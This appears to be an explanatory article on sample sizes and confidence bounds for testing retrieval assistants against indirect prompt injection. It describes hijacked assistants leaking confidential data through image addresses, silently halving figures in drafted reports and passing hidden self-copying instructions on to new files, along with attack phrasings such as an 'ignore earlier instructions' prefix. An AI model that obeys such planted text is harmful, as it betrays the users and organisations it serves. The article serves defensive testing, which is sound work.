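# Sample sizes and acceptance thresholds for testing retrieval assistants against indirect prompt injection

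## What is being tested and what a release decision asks

A retrieval assistant is a language model that searches a collection of documents and answers from what it finds. It is also called a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, after a design that Facebook's AI research team introduced in 2020. Companies use these assistants to answer questions about their own email, files and wikis, which a model's training does not cover. The model receives the user's request and the retrieved documents together as text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions it should follow from material it should only read. Anyone who can get a document into the collection can therefore try to give the assistant instructions.

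In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content the model will read, to make it obey the attacker instead of the user. A planted document is the document, email or page that carries those instructions. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats the planting as only the first of seven steps in an intrusion, when the malicious text enters the system.

An organisation can test for the weakness before its staff start using the assistant. Testers plant their own documents, run the assistant many times and count how often an attack works. How many runs they need, and how many successful attacks they can accept and still release the assistant, depend first on how the assistant finds its documents.

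### From document to answer

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into building an index, retrieving from it and generating a response. For example, an employee in purchasing might ask which payment terms a supplier has offered.

Indexing happens before a user asks a question. Software splits each document into passages called chunks. Large chunks blur the main point of a passage, while very small ones split up its meaning. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors close together.

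When the employee's question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and looks for the nearest chunks. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. Many systems combine this search by meaning with an ordinary keyword search. A second model, the reranker, then compares each chunk on the resulting rough shortlist with the question more carefully and keeps the best few. Software puts those chunks and the question into a single prompt, called the context. The chunks in it are the only part of the collection that the model receives. The model then writes its answer or, if it has tools, takes an action such as creating a file or running code.

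A planted document enters at the indexing step and looks like any other document. To do harm, it must meet two conditions, which Mu and colleagues set out for the related case of texts planted to make an assistant give false answers. Its text must resemble the question closely enough for the search to return it, and once in the context it must change what the model produces. For an injected instruction, the second condition means that the model follows the instruction. An attack can fail on either condition, and a tester who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether the model resisted the instruction or never received it.

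Commercial products follow the same outline. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, queries the index before it sends the prompt to the model and again after the model replies. According to Microsoft, the index adds content from a user's mailbox in near real time and new files on shared sites once a day. An attacker's email can therefore become searchable almost as soon as it arrives, but a tester who plants a shared file and starts immediately may be running the test before the file is indexed.

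Access rights give only limited protection against indirect prompt injection. Copilot shows each user only material they already have permission to see, which keeps employees out of one another's files. But those permissions also cover emails that an attacker sends to the employee. If Copilot follows instructions in such an email, the attacker is directing a program that can read everything the employee can.

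### How outsiders' text gets into an internal collection

A collection is called "internal" because of who may search it, but it can still contain text written by outsiders. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* lists emails, files, chats, meetings, the public web and user attachments among the assistant's sources.

Inbound email is the most open route, since the attacker needs only an address. In 2026, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed that hidden instructions in outside emails could make Outlook's version of Copilot change the appointment times in a daily summary and insert internal material into a reply to the attacker (iTnews, *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*).

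Shared files come from customers, suppliers and websites, and an employee who saves one to a work folder adds it to the collection. The assistant can then retrieve the file without the employee selecting it again. The Hacker News reports that in one of Måløy's tests, Copilot searched for a quarterly report and retrieved a malicious market analysis from a different folder than the other sources.

Tickets and wikis are usually stored in separate systems, which companies link to the assistant with software called connectors. Jindal (2026), writing for Microsoft, names ServiceNow, which many firms use for support requests, and the wiki program Confluence as examples of sources that connectors add to Copilot's index. An employee's assistant may therefore retrieve text that a customer typed into a support form. Few outsiders can edit a company's wiki, but employees often paste outside text into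 it.

The last route is the assistant's own output. If the assistant drafts a report from a planted document and an employee saves it, the collection then holds a file under the employee's name that may contain the attacker's instructions. Saved memories can work in a similar way. iTnews describes a web page that could make Copilot store an unwanted memory when a user asked for a summary. The memory remained in that user's later sessions until someone deleted it.

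### Two cases from 2026

On 3 December 2026 the security company Cato Networks published three ways of stealing data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) calls them zero-click chains because the victim does not have to open the attacker's email, follow a link or approve anything. If Copilot processes the email while carrying out an ordinary request, it gathers confidential information and sends it out. Each chain uses a different route to send the data.

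Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes three ways an attacker could get information out of Copilot. In one, Copilot put the information into the web address of an image, which Microsoft's search engine Bing then fetched from the attacker's server. In another, it created an office file containing such an address, and a Microsoft background service opened the address. The third used Copilot's tool for running code, which was supposed to have no access to the outside network. Microsoft fixed all three between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

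The same team, as Aim Security (2025), had earlier found a flaw of the same kind, EchoLeak. Its co-founder told Fortune (2025) that this took about three months of reverse-engineering Copilot. Microsoft fixed that flaw too and added further defences.

The ReLeak researchers used AI agents to write and try out malicious prompts, so the search for a working attack was partly automated. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) quotes Cato's finding that Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one "presented as a routine business requirement". A test made up entirely of direct instructions could therefore have recorded no successful attacks against a vulnerable assistant.

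The second case concerns altered documents. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) disclosed on 28 July 2026 that a Word file with hidden instructions could make Copilot tamper with a report that it was drafting from that file. In the demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure and copied the instructions into the new report in small white letters that a reader would miss. The model still receives the instructions as ordinary text, because Word removes colour and font size before passing the text on. When Måløy then used the infected report as source material for the next quarter's report, without the original file, Copilot again halved the figures and copied the instructions into the new draft.

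Each such step needs a person to start a drafting or editing job, so the infection does not spread on its own. The Hacker News notes that the disclosure reports no use by real attackers. Måløy points to an earlier demonstration, Morris II, in which self-copying instructions spread between email assistants. The programmer Simon Willison, who has followed prompt injection for years, wrote the day after the disclosure that he had not seen hidden text of this sort copy itself before (Willison, 2026). By then, two rounds of fixes had failed to close the weakness.

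### What testers count

The basic unit of a test is the scenario, which consists of a user task, a set of documents, a place for the attack and a defined harm. The ReLeak case suggests a scenario in which an employee asks for a summary of the week's supplier emails, and one of the two hundred messages in the mailbox is planted. The harm occurs if a confidential price reaches a server outside the company. An attempt is one run of one attack in one scenario. Attempts are worth repeating because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same planted email may fail in one run and work in another.

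A judge, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides whether each attempt succeeded. A short program can detect a leaked price by checking whether the price reaches a server that the testers control. Halved figures are also easy to check against the originals. A summary that subtly favours one supplier is harder to judge, and two careful people might disagree about it.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attack achieved its goal. The two shares can differ widely. Take a test with 20 scenarios and five attempts in each, 100 attempts in all. The judge records six successes, five of them in a single scenario and the sixth in another:

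| Unit counted | Successes | Total | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 2 | 20 | 10% |

Both figures are correct, but a bare "ASR of 6%" could mean either. The scenario figure also depends on the number of attempts made in each scenario. Success within *k* attempts is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts in a scenario succeeds, and it rises quickly with *k*. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, an attacker who sends five emails succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

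### What a confidence bound means

Suppose now that none of the 100 attempts had worked. The measured rate would be zero, but the true rate could still be higher. The true rate is the one testers would find if they could keep making attempts of the same kind indefinitely. An assistant with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of resisting all 100 independent attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). With a true rate of 3%, the chance falls to just under 5%. Zero successes in 100 attempts is therefore good evidence against a rate much above 3%, but weak evidence against a rate of 1%.

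The upper confidence bound expresses this reasoning as one number, the highest true rate still compatible with the result at a stated confidence, here 95%. For no successes in 100 attempts it is about 3%, and for six it is 11.5%. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent. In the small test above they are not, since five of the six successes came from one scenario, so a bound that accounted for this would probably be higher.

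The 95% describes how often the method works, not the probability that the true rate is below 3%. Testers who always calculate their bounds this way will get one at or above the true rate in at least 95% of their tests, but they can't tell from a result whether that test is one of the exceptions. The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack that the testers sampled. It accounts for chance in the sampling, but not for a type of attack that nobody included, such as ReLeak's business requirement in a test full of direct orders, or for a judge that misses successful attacks.

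Even a sound bound limits only the success rate per attempt, so the number of successful attacks also depends on how many attempts attackers make. At a rate of 3%, a thousand planted emails would lead to about thirty successful attacks.

### The question at release

The person who approves the assistant for release has the number of trials and the number of successful attacks, and needs to know what the organisation can claim from them. The calculation is short once the team has settled on the estimand, the exact quantity that the measured rate is meant to estimate. The estimand might be the share of known attacks that work on the first try, or the chance that a patient attacker gets through within a week. The same test can give a good estimate of the first and almost no information about the second.

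A team can also set its decision rule before it sees any results. Under an acceptance plan (*n*, *c*), testers run *n* independent trials and accept the assistant if at most *c* attacks succeed. The clean test above would pass under the plan (100, 0), but an assistant with a 1% attack success rate would also pass more than a third of the time.

People disagree about whether any such plan is a sensible basis for release, and there are three main views. The first is that testing is a sampling problem, so testers should write down a fixed set of attacks that represents the threat, run enough of them, and base the decision on the upper bound on the attack success rate. The second is that a fixed set measures the wrong thing, because a real attacker changes the attack in response to what the system does, so a test has to include an adaptive attacker. The third is that no success rate can justify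 release, because an attacker needs only one success, and that the decision should depend instead on what the assistant could do once hijacked.

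## The case for a fixed test set: how published benchmarks are built

A fixed test set is a collection of attacks, documents and scoring rules that testers write down before testing and then leave unchanged. A benchmark is a fixed test set that researchers publish for others to use. Large AI developers already report results on fixed test sets when they release a model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic used a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART) in its May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI used an internal test of known attacks in its report on GPT-5.5, and Meta used AgentDojo, which dates from 2024.

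### Reasons to fix the attacks in advance

A fixed test set makes two test runs comparable. Suppose a company updates the model behind its assistant, and the success rate per attempt falls from 6% to 2% on the same attacks. The update is the likely explanation, unless the drop is due to chance. If the testers had written new attacks for the second run, they couldn't tell whether the assistant had become more resistant or the attacks were weaker.

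Testers can compare defences in the same way. For their OpenRAG-Soc benchmark, Guo and Wei (2026, *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*) hid instructions in social-media-style web pages and ran the same pages through several versions of a retrieval assistant. Removing hidden parts of each page's code cut the share of queries where hidden text worked from 34.0% to 12.3%, but made almost no difference to attacks using zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen (23.2% before, 23.0% after). Cleaning up unusual characters instead cut the success rate of zero-width attacks to 7.8% but left hidden text at 33.1%. A company concerned about both kinds of attack would need both defences.

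Rerunning old attacks is much cheaper than finding new ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition in which the security company Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes and 464 people attacked 13 models. The organisers later reran up to 2,679 of the successful attacks on each of 15 models, which took computing time but didn't require anyone to write new attacks. A company can likewise rerun its own test set whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the search settings.

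Outsiders can check any case in a fixed test set. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, used GPT-4 to draft the attackers' instructions and found on review that about 30% lacked a necessary detail. One instruction was to sell Bitcoin, but it did not name the currency to sell it for. An assistant that asked for the currency would have seemed to resist the attack, so the researchers added the missing details. Reviewers can also find scoring errors. *Gray Swan*, a web summary of the company's work for Anthropic, reports that the two companies found and corrected grading mistakes in ART.

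For a company, the most practical use of a fixed test set may be checking fixes. A tester who reruns the same file after each update, such as Måløy's self-copying Word document, learns whether the latest fix works against it.

A fixed list also suits an acceptance plan because nobody can drop an inconvenient attack after seeing the results. The list is useful even if it doesn't cover everything an attacker might try. An assistant that leaks prices in response to an attack published two years ago has a known fault, and running the known attacks is the easiest way to find it.

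### Tasks, goals and wording

Testers begin by choosing tasks that users would give the assistant, along with the clean documents it needs for them. For BIPIA, the first benchmark of indirect prompt injection, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2023) drew mostly on existing collections of emails, news articles and tables (*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*). For *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote 97 tasks by hand for simulated office, messaging, travel and banking programs.

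Each task also needs a run without any attack, because an assistant that performs tasks poorly can look secure. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They suggest that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection had worked.

The next step is to define the attacker's goals, which must be specific enough to check. The 62 goals in InjecAgent include transferring $3,000, unlocking a front door and emailing someone's medical records to an outsider. The assistant must also be able to carry out the goal. AgentDojo therefore includes a control run in which the user openly asks for what the attacker wants, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains. If the assistant can't complete the task in the control run, its failure to complete it under attack isn't evidence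 of resistance.

Testers must then decide how to word the planted instruction, and small changes in wording can greatly change the attack's success rate. Zhan and colleagues ran every case twice, once with the instruction alone and once with a fixed sentence before it telling the model to ignore all earlier instructions. Adding that sentence raised the success rate against GPT-4 from 24% to 47% but lowered it against Claude 2 from 11% to 3%, perhaps because such a blunt command made the attack easier to recognize. In AgentDojo, addressing the user by the wrong name cut the success rate against GPT-4o from 45.8% to 23.2%.

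In both BIPIA and AgentDojo, injected instructions worked best near the end of a text. The instructions must also sit somewhere an outsider can write to, such as the body of an email. Gray Swan applied this rule to 85 recorded sessions of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan accepted only places that any malicious person could reasonably reach and that could hold text of any length.

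### Thousands of cases from short lists

The lists are short, but combining them produces very large numbers. BIPIA's test portion has 350 text documents and 75 malicious instructions to go with them, and each instruction goes at the beginning, middle or end of each document:

350 documents × 75 instructions × 3 positions = 78,750 cases

Fifty samples of program code, each combined with 50 instructions in the same three positions, add 7,500 cases and bring the total to 86,250. The instructions in the full set cover only 25 types of attack, with five examples of each. One more type of text attack would add 5,250 cases, while another 100 news articles would add 22,500 cases but no new attacks.

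InjecAgent multiplies 17 user tasks by 62 attacker goals to get 1,054 cases. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, but its designers combined them only within each of the four simulated environments, since an assistant for bank transfers has no tool for booking a hotel:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Messaging | 21 | 5 | 105 |
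| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The collection has since grown to more than 900 combinations.

Crossing can show where an attack works, for example that an instruction fails in a short email but succeeds at the end of a long report. It cannot add an idea that was missing from the lists, such as ReLeak's routine business requirement, however many documents the testers add.

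Cases that share a task or an attack also tend to succeed or fail together, so 1,054 combinations carry less information than 1,054 unrelated tests. In InjecAgent, the user task had a stronger influence on success than the attacker's goal, although there were fewer user tasks than goals. Zhan and colleagues measured how closely each was associated with success, on a scale from 0 to 1. For attacks that did direct harm, the figure was 0.28 for the user task and 0.18 for the attacker's goal. Attacks worked more often when planted in text that could be about anything, such as a tweet, than in a narrow field such as the name of a calendar event. A tester with a limited budget might therefore learn more from adding user tasks than from adding attacker goals.

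### What counts as success

The most reliable way to score a test is to check what the assistant did. In AgentDojo, a program examines the simulated mailbox, calendar or bank account after each run to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because a planted instruction that hijacks the assistant might hijack the judge too.

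Some harms exist only in the wording of an answer. One BIPIA example makes a news summary advertise fake antivirus software, which leaves no trace in a mailbox or account. Yi and colleagues therefore combined fixed rules, a language model as judge and a program that recognises languages. Guo and Wei used pattern checks and a small classifier, and had people label a sample of the answers. The classifier caught 89% of the successful attacks, and 92% of the answers it flagged were real successes. Because their paper prints the counts for the sample, readers can see that they add up to 1,400 answers, not the 1,200 it reports.

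Many attacks have several steps, and the measured success rate depends on which step counts as success. In InjecAgent's data-theft attacks, the assistant must first read the private information and then send it out. When GPT-3.5 received its tool-use instructions through the prompt, it took the first step in 37.6% of these cases and completed both in 28.8%. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) notes that WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, separates partial progress from completion.

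Gray Swan's competition used a stricter test. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the assistant carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no hint of it. A program checked the action and a language model judged the reply. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts produced the harmful action, but only 8.5% met both conditions. A company that regards any leak as a failure, even one the user could notice, should use the 16% figure.

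### Pasted or retrieved text

Most of these benchmarks skip the search and put the planted text straight into the prompt, as if the assistant had just fetched it. BIPIA and InjecAgent do this, and so does *LLM-PIEval* (Ramakrishna, Majmudar and colleagues), although it was designed with retrieval assistants in mind. *LLM-PIEval* takes passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, adds an instruction to each and presents the altered passage to the model as a search result. The competition's organisers prepared a conversation with an empty slot for the attacker's text.

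In AgentDojo the assistant has to open the email or file itself, but the designers put the planted text in data that a correct solution needs. OpenRAG-Soc has a real search step over an index of 6,200 pages. By default the assistant receives the five best passages for each query, so a planted page reaches it only if one of the page's passages ranks in the top five. Of the benchmarks here, OpenRAG-Soc is the closest to an assistant searching a company's files. The rates from tests with pasted text measure how often an attack works once the search has delivered it.

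The newest set is the Gray Swan indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark, a successor to the competition described above. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes 28 new scenarios in coding, computer use and other tool use, with 1,130 attacks aimed at irreversible harm such as leaking or destroying data. Because the benchmark builds on the competition's design, the table lists the competition's scoring and delivery methods for it.

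| Benchmark | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attack templates | Success check | Planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, Yi and colleagues | 5 applications, 400 test documents | 125 test instructions of 25 types | Bare instruction, 3 positions | Rules, model judge, language detection | Pasted |
| LLM-PIEval, Ramakrishna and colleagues | SQuAD questions, number of distinct ones not reported | 150 commands to other software | 2 | Complete and valid command | Pasted |
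| InjecAgent, Zhan and colleagues | 17 | 62 | 2 | Program reads the tool calls | Pasted |
| AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues | 97 | 27 | 1 standard, 4 compared | Program inspects the result | Fetched with tools |
| OpenRAG-Soc, Guo and Wei | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported, 5 hiding methods | Pattern checks and classifier | Retrieved by search |
| IPI benchmark, Anthropic | 28 scenarios | One per scenario | Not reported, 1,130 attacks | Program, usually with a model judge | Pasted |

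### Duplicates and near-copies

Testers remove duplicates before they publish, and how many they find depends on what they count as the same. For LLM-PIEval, Ramakrishna and colleagues used two language models to generate 530 possible commands for an assistant. They cut these to 150 because many did the same job under different names, such as two that looked up a bank balance. They then wrote two kinds of test prompt, 750 of each, for an average of five of each kind per command.

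The competition's organisers removed only exact copies, which a program can detect by comparing a short fingerprint of each text. Changing one letter changes the fingerprint, so near-copies remained. When Dziemian and colleagues later compared the successful attacks by meaning, they found 63 near-copies of a single template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. All 63 came from one participant, and they covered 21 scenarios and nine models. A defence that recognised this template might stop all of them at once, and the measured rate of successful attacks would then fall by more than blocking one idea justifies.

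### What selection does to the rate

About 97% of the attempts in the competition failed. The organisers built their benchmark only from the successes, taking up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario.

Selecting attacks that had already succeeded changed what the success rate measures. Across all attempts, between 0.5% and 8.5% had succeeded, depending on the model. When the organisers reran the 2,679 selected attacks, the range was 2.5% to 53%. The original rate estimates how often a participant's attempt works, while the rate on the selected set estimates how often an attack works if it has already worked at least once, usually on a different model.

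A company wants to know something else again, namely how often the attacks that *its* attackers send would succeed. Suppose outsiders send 1,000 different malicious emails. Of these, 100 have worked on other models, and 10% of them work on the company's assistant. The other 900 have never worked elsewhere, and 2% of them work:

| Emails | Number | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on other models | 100 | 10% | 10 |
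| Never worked elsewhere | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 2.8% | 28 |

A test set made from the emails that worked on other models would give a rate of 10%, more than three times the true figure, and would leave out 18 of the 28 attacks that actually succeed. If attackers write most of their emails for this particular assistant, such a test set may instead understate the danger.

A benchmark's results also depend on which models its attacks first succeeded against. In the competition's data, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, had a 0% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5. A benchmark built only from the Qwen3 VL attacks would have given Claude Opus 4.5 an almost perfect result.

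This problem is extreme for anyone who uses the competition's public attacks. To limit misuse, the organisers released only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed commercial models. An assistant built on one of those closed models will almost certainly show an attack success rate near zero on this set, which is very weak evidence that it is secure. The organisers will run the full set for others on request, but keeping the attacks private makes them harder to audit.

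The newer IPI benchmark uses attacks selected because they worked on many models. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not directly comparable with the others, because participants had attacked that model to produce the set. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a similar warning about Gray Swan's 85-session test, whose attacking program had trained against Claude models.

Selecting attacks is still useful because more of them succeed. A thousand ordinary competition attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 would produce about five successes, and a thousand runs of the selected attacks would produce about 25. With more successes, testers need fewer runs to see a difference between two versions of an assistant. The selected set works well as a hard test given to every version, as long as nobody treats the success rate as a forecast for real attacks.

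### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when systems score so close to perfect that it can no longer distinguish between them. The Decoder reported that an attacker with 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark had a 63% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. By mid-2026 Anthropic had replaced ART with the IPI benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum on ART for several releases. Anthropic also said that Claude models had saturated most public prompt injection benchmarks.

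The replacement test set may also soon stop distinguishing between the most robust models. Single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, which would mean about two successes if each of the 1,130 attacks ran once. Anthropic later described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the same benchmark. Other developers' models failed far more often, so the set can still distinguish between them.

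A near-perfect result can mean that a model has become better at ignoring planted instructions in general, or that its developer has dealt with the particular ones in the test. Developers have had the chance to do the latter, because the competition's organisers gave each company the attacks on its own models to help it improve them. Zhan and colleagues called their test "point-in-time" because a developer could easily filter out its fixed sentence. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) concludes that specific cases are becoming much easier to block, while prevention in general remains impossible.

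Benchmark designers have responded by adding new material. Debenedetti and colleagues found a static list unsatisfactory from the start and built AgentDojo to let others add attacks and defences. AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes documents with helpful instructions that the assistant needs for its task, so a system cannot do well by ignoring every instruction it reads. Gray Swan's organisers plan to refresh their attacks every quarter.

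Results on new attacks can't be compared directly with earlier results, so a company that refreshes its test set should keep the old attacks and report separate rates for old and new. Saturation matters less to the company than to someone ranking the leading models. ART stopped being useful to Anthropic once every new Claude model passed it, but a company about to release an assistant wants the known attacks to fail. The company's own search settings, tools and documents may also expose weaknesses that did not appear when the developer tested the model alone.

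## Sample sizes and confidence intervals for a fixed test set

The number of trials a company needs to run with a fixed set of attacks depends on what it wants to claim. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed, it needs about 300 trials in which no attack succeeds. To show that an update has cut the success rate from 1% to 0.5%, it may need more than 7,000 trials.

The formulas below assume that every trial has the same chance of success and that trials are independent, so knowing one result doesn't help predict another. Attacks written from one template usually aren't independent, and a team that ignores this will overstate its evidence. The formulas also treat the test cases as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of attacks, and the true rate is the success rate across that population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats benchmark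 questions the same way.

### The margin-of-error formula

Pollsters use a standard formula to decide how many people to ask, and testers can use the same one. Count each successful attack as 1 and each failure as 0. If attacks succeed with probability *p*, the variance of a single result is *p*(1 − *p*), and the variance of the average of *n* independent results is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of that is the standard error, which measures how far the measured rate typically falls from the true one:

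standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

When *n* is large, the measured rate roughly follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate 95% of the time. To keep that distance down to a chosen margin *e*, testers set *e* = *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *z* is 1.96, and solve for *n*:

*n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*²

The formula requires a value for *p*, which the testers don't yet know. The cautious choice is 50%, because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest there. For a margin of plus or minus five percentage points:

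*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.16

Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) chose their sample this way in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*. They had a language model write 384 different attacks and ran each one 50 times against a simulated application, for a total of 19,200 runs. They were comparing programs that generate attacks, and a margin of five points may be good enough for that.

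A five-point margin is useless for an assistant whose true rate is near 1%. The range would run from −4% to 6%, which includes both an assistant that never fails and one that fails 5% of the time. With 384 trials, the actual margin would be about one point, because *p*(1 − *p*) is much smaller at 1% than at 50%, but that is still as large as the rate itself.

Using an attack success rate of 1% in the formula with the same five-percentage-point margin gives an even worse plan, with only 16 trials. An assistant with that rate would have no successful attacks in 16 trials 85% of the time. The margin has to shrink along with the rate. Measuring a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,520 trials, and measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a twentieth of a percentage point takes about 15,350.

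### Three intervals for a small count

Suppose the team runs 200 trials and two attacks succeed, a measured rate of 1%. Three common methods give a 95% confidence interval for this rate.

The normal interval uses the standard error from above, with the measured rate p̂ in place of the unknown true rate:

p̂ ± *z*√(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n*) = 1% ± 1.96 × 0.70%

The result is −0.38% to 2.38%. The lower end is impossible.

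The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, starts from the same bell curve but calculates the standard error differently. For each candidate true rate *p*, it uses the standard error that *p* itself would produce, and it keeps every *p* that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors from the measured rate. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

[p̂ + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

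For two successes in 200, the centre of the interval is 1.92% and the half-width is 1.65 percentage points, so it runs from 0.27% to 3.57%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, does without the bell curve and uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the true rate at which two or fewer successes would have a probability of only 2.5%:

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ + 200*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹⁹ + 19,900*p*²(1 − *p*)¹⁹⁸ = 0.025

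The three terms are the probabilities of zero, one and two successes. At *p* = 3.57% they are 0.07%, 0.52% and 1.91%, which add up to 2.5%. The lower end is 0.12%, the rate at which the probability of two or more successes is 2.5%.

| Method | 2 successes in 200 | 0 successes in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.38% to 2.38% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.27% to 3.57% | 0% to 1.88% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.12% to 3.57% | 0% to 1.83% |

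The normal interval is unreliable when successful injections are rare. If none of 200 injection attempts succeeds, the interval has zero width and contains only a success rate of 0%. With a true rate of 1%, this would happen in 13% of such tests. Across all possible results, the "95%" interval would contain the true rate only about 86.5% of the time, and nearly all the misses would make the assistant look safer than it is.

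In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found the same weakness in simulations. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve used for normal intervals. When true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, normal intervals from 100 trials contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Miller had recommended the normal interval a few months earlier for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for tests with thousands. For attacks, though, the number of successes matters more than the number of trials. A thousand trials at a 0.1% success rate produce one success on average, and none 37% of the time.

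When attacks often succeed, the choice of interval makes little difference. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the tickets, alerts and logs that AI agents read while helping to run a computer network. Agents with no defence took an unsafe action in 198 of 240 trials, or 82.5%. The normal interval for that result is 77.7% to 87.3%, and the Wilson interval is 77.2% to 86.8%.

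The Wilson interval is a good way to describe a measured rate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it. Arawjo (2026) also recommends it in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, based on simulations with fewer than 100 cases, and warns against using the bootstrap at that size. The bootstrap is a popular method that repeatedly draws new samples from the team's own results and measures how much the rate varies. If all 200 results are failures, every new sample contains only failures, so the bootstrap gives the same zero-width interval as the normal formula.

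The Wilson interval is an approximation, and its upper limit can be too low. A release decision concerns only how high the true rate might be, so the bound can be one-sided, with the whole 5% allowance for error on the upper side. After 240 trials with no successful injections, the one-sided Wilson bound is 1.11%, while the exact bound is 1.24%. If the true rate were just above 1.11%, 240 trials would produce no successful injections 6.8% of the time, which exceeds the 5% allowance.

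Clopper-Pearson intervals have the opposite fault. Their coverage guarantee holds for any true rate, but they are often wider than necessary, so a team that uses them will sometimes reject an assistant whose true rate is acceptable. For a release decision, that is usually better than accepting an assistant whose rate is too high. In the example, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound for two successes in 200 is 3.11%.

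### When no attack succeeds

The exact bound is easy to calculate after a clean run. An assistant with a true rate *p* resists one attack with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attacks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. It is slightly cautious. For 10 trials it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 25.9%, but the difference is negligible above a few dozen trials.

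Solving for *n* instead gives the number of clean trials that a target bound requires, *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up:

| Target upper bound | Rule of three | Exact number of clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 59 |
| 2% | 150 | 149 |
| 1% | 300 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2,995 |

Halving the bound doubles the number of trials required, whereas halving the margin in the margin-of-error formula quadruples it. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires fewer extra trials than halving the bound. A 1% bound takes 299 clean trials at 95% confidence and 459 at 99%.

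These are the smallest sample sizes that can support each claim, and an assistant needs a true attack success rate well below the target to have a good chance of passing. With a true rate of 0.5%, half the 1% target, it would complete 299 trials without a successful attack only 22% of the time. Larger plans that allow a few successful attacks reduce the risk of rejecting a good assistant.

Some teams would rather state the probability that the true rate is below 1%. An ordinary confidence bound does not provide this, but the Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues also recommend does, if the team accepts a starting assumption that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After a clean run, its 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)), the same as the exact bound with one extra trial. The choice between the two methods therefore barely changes how many trials the test needs.

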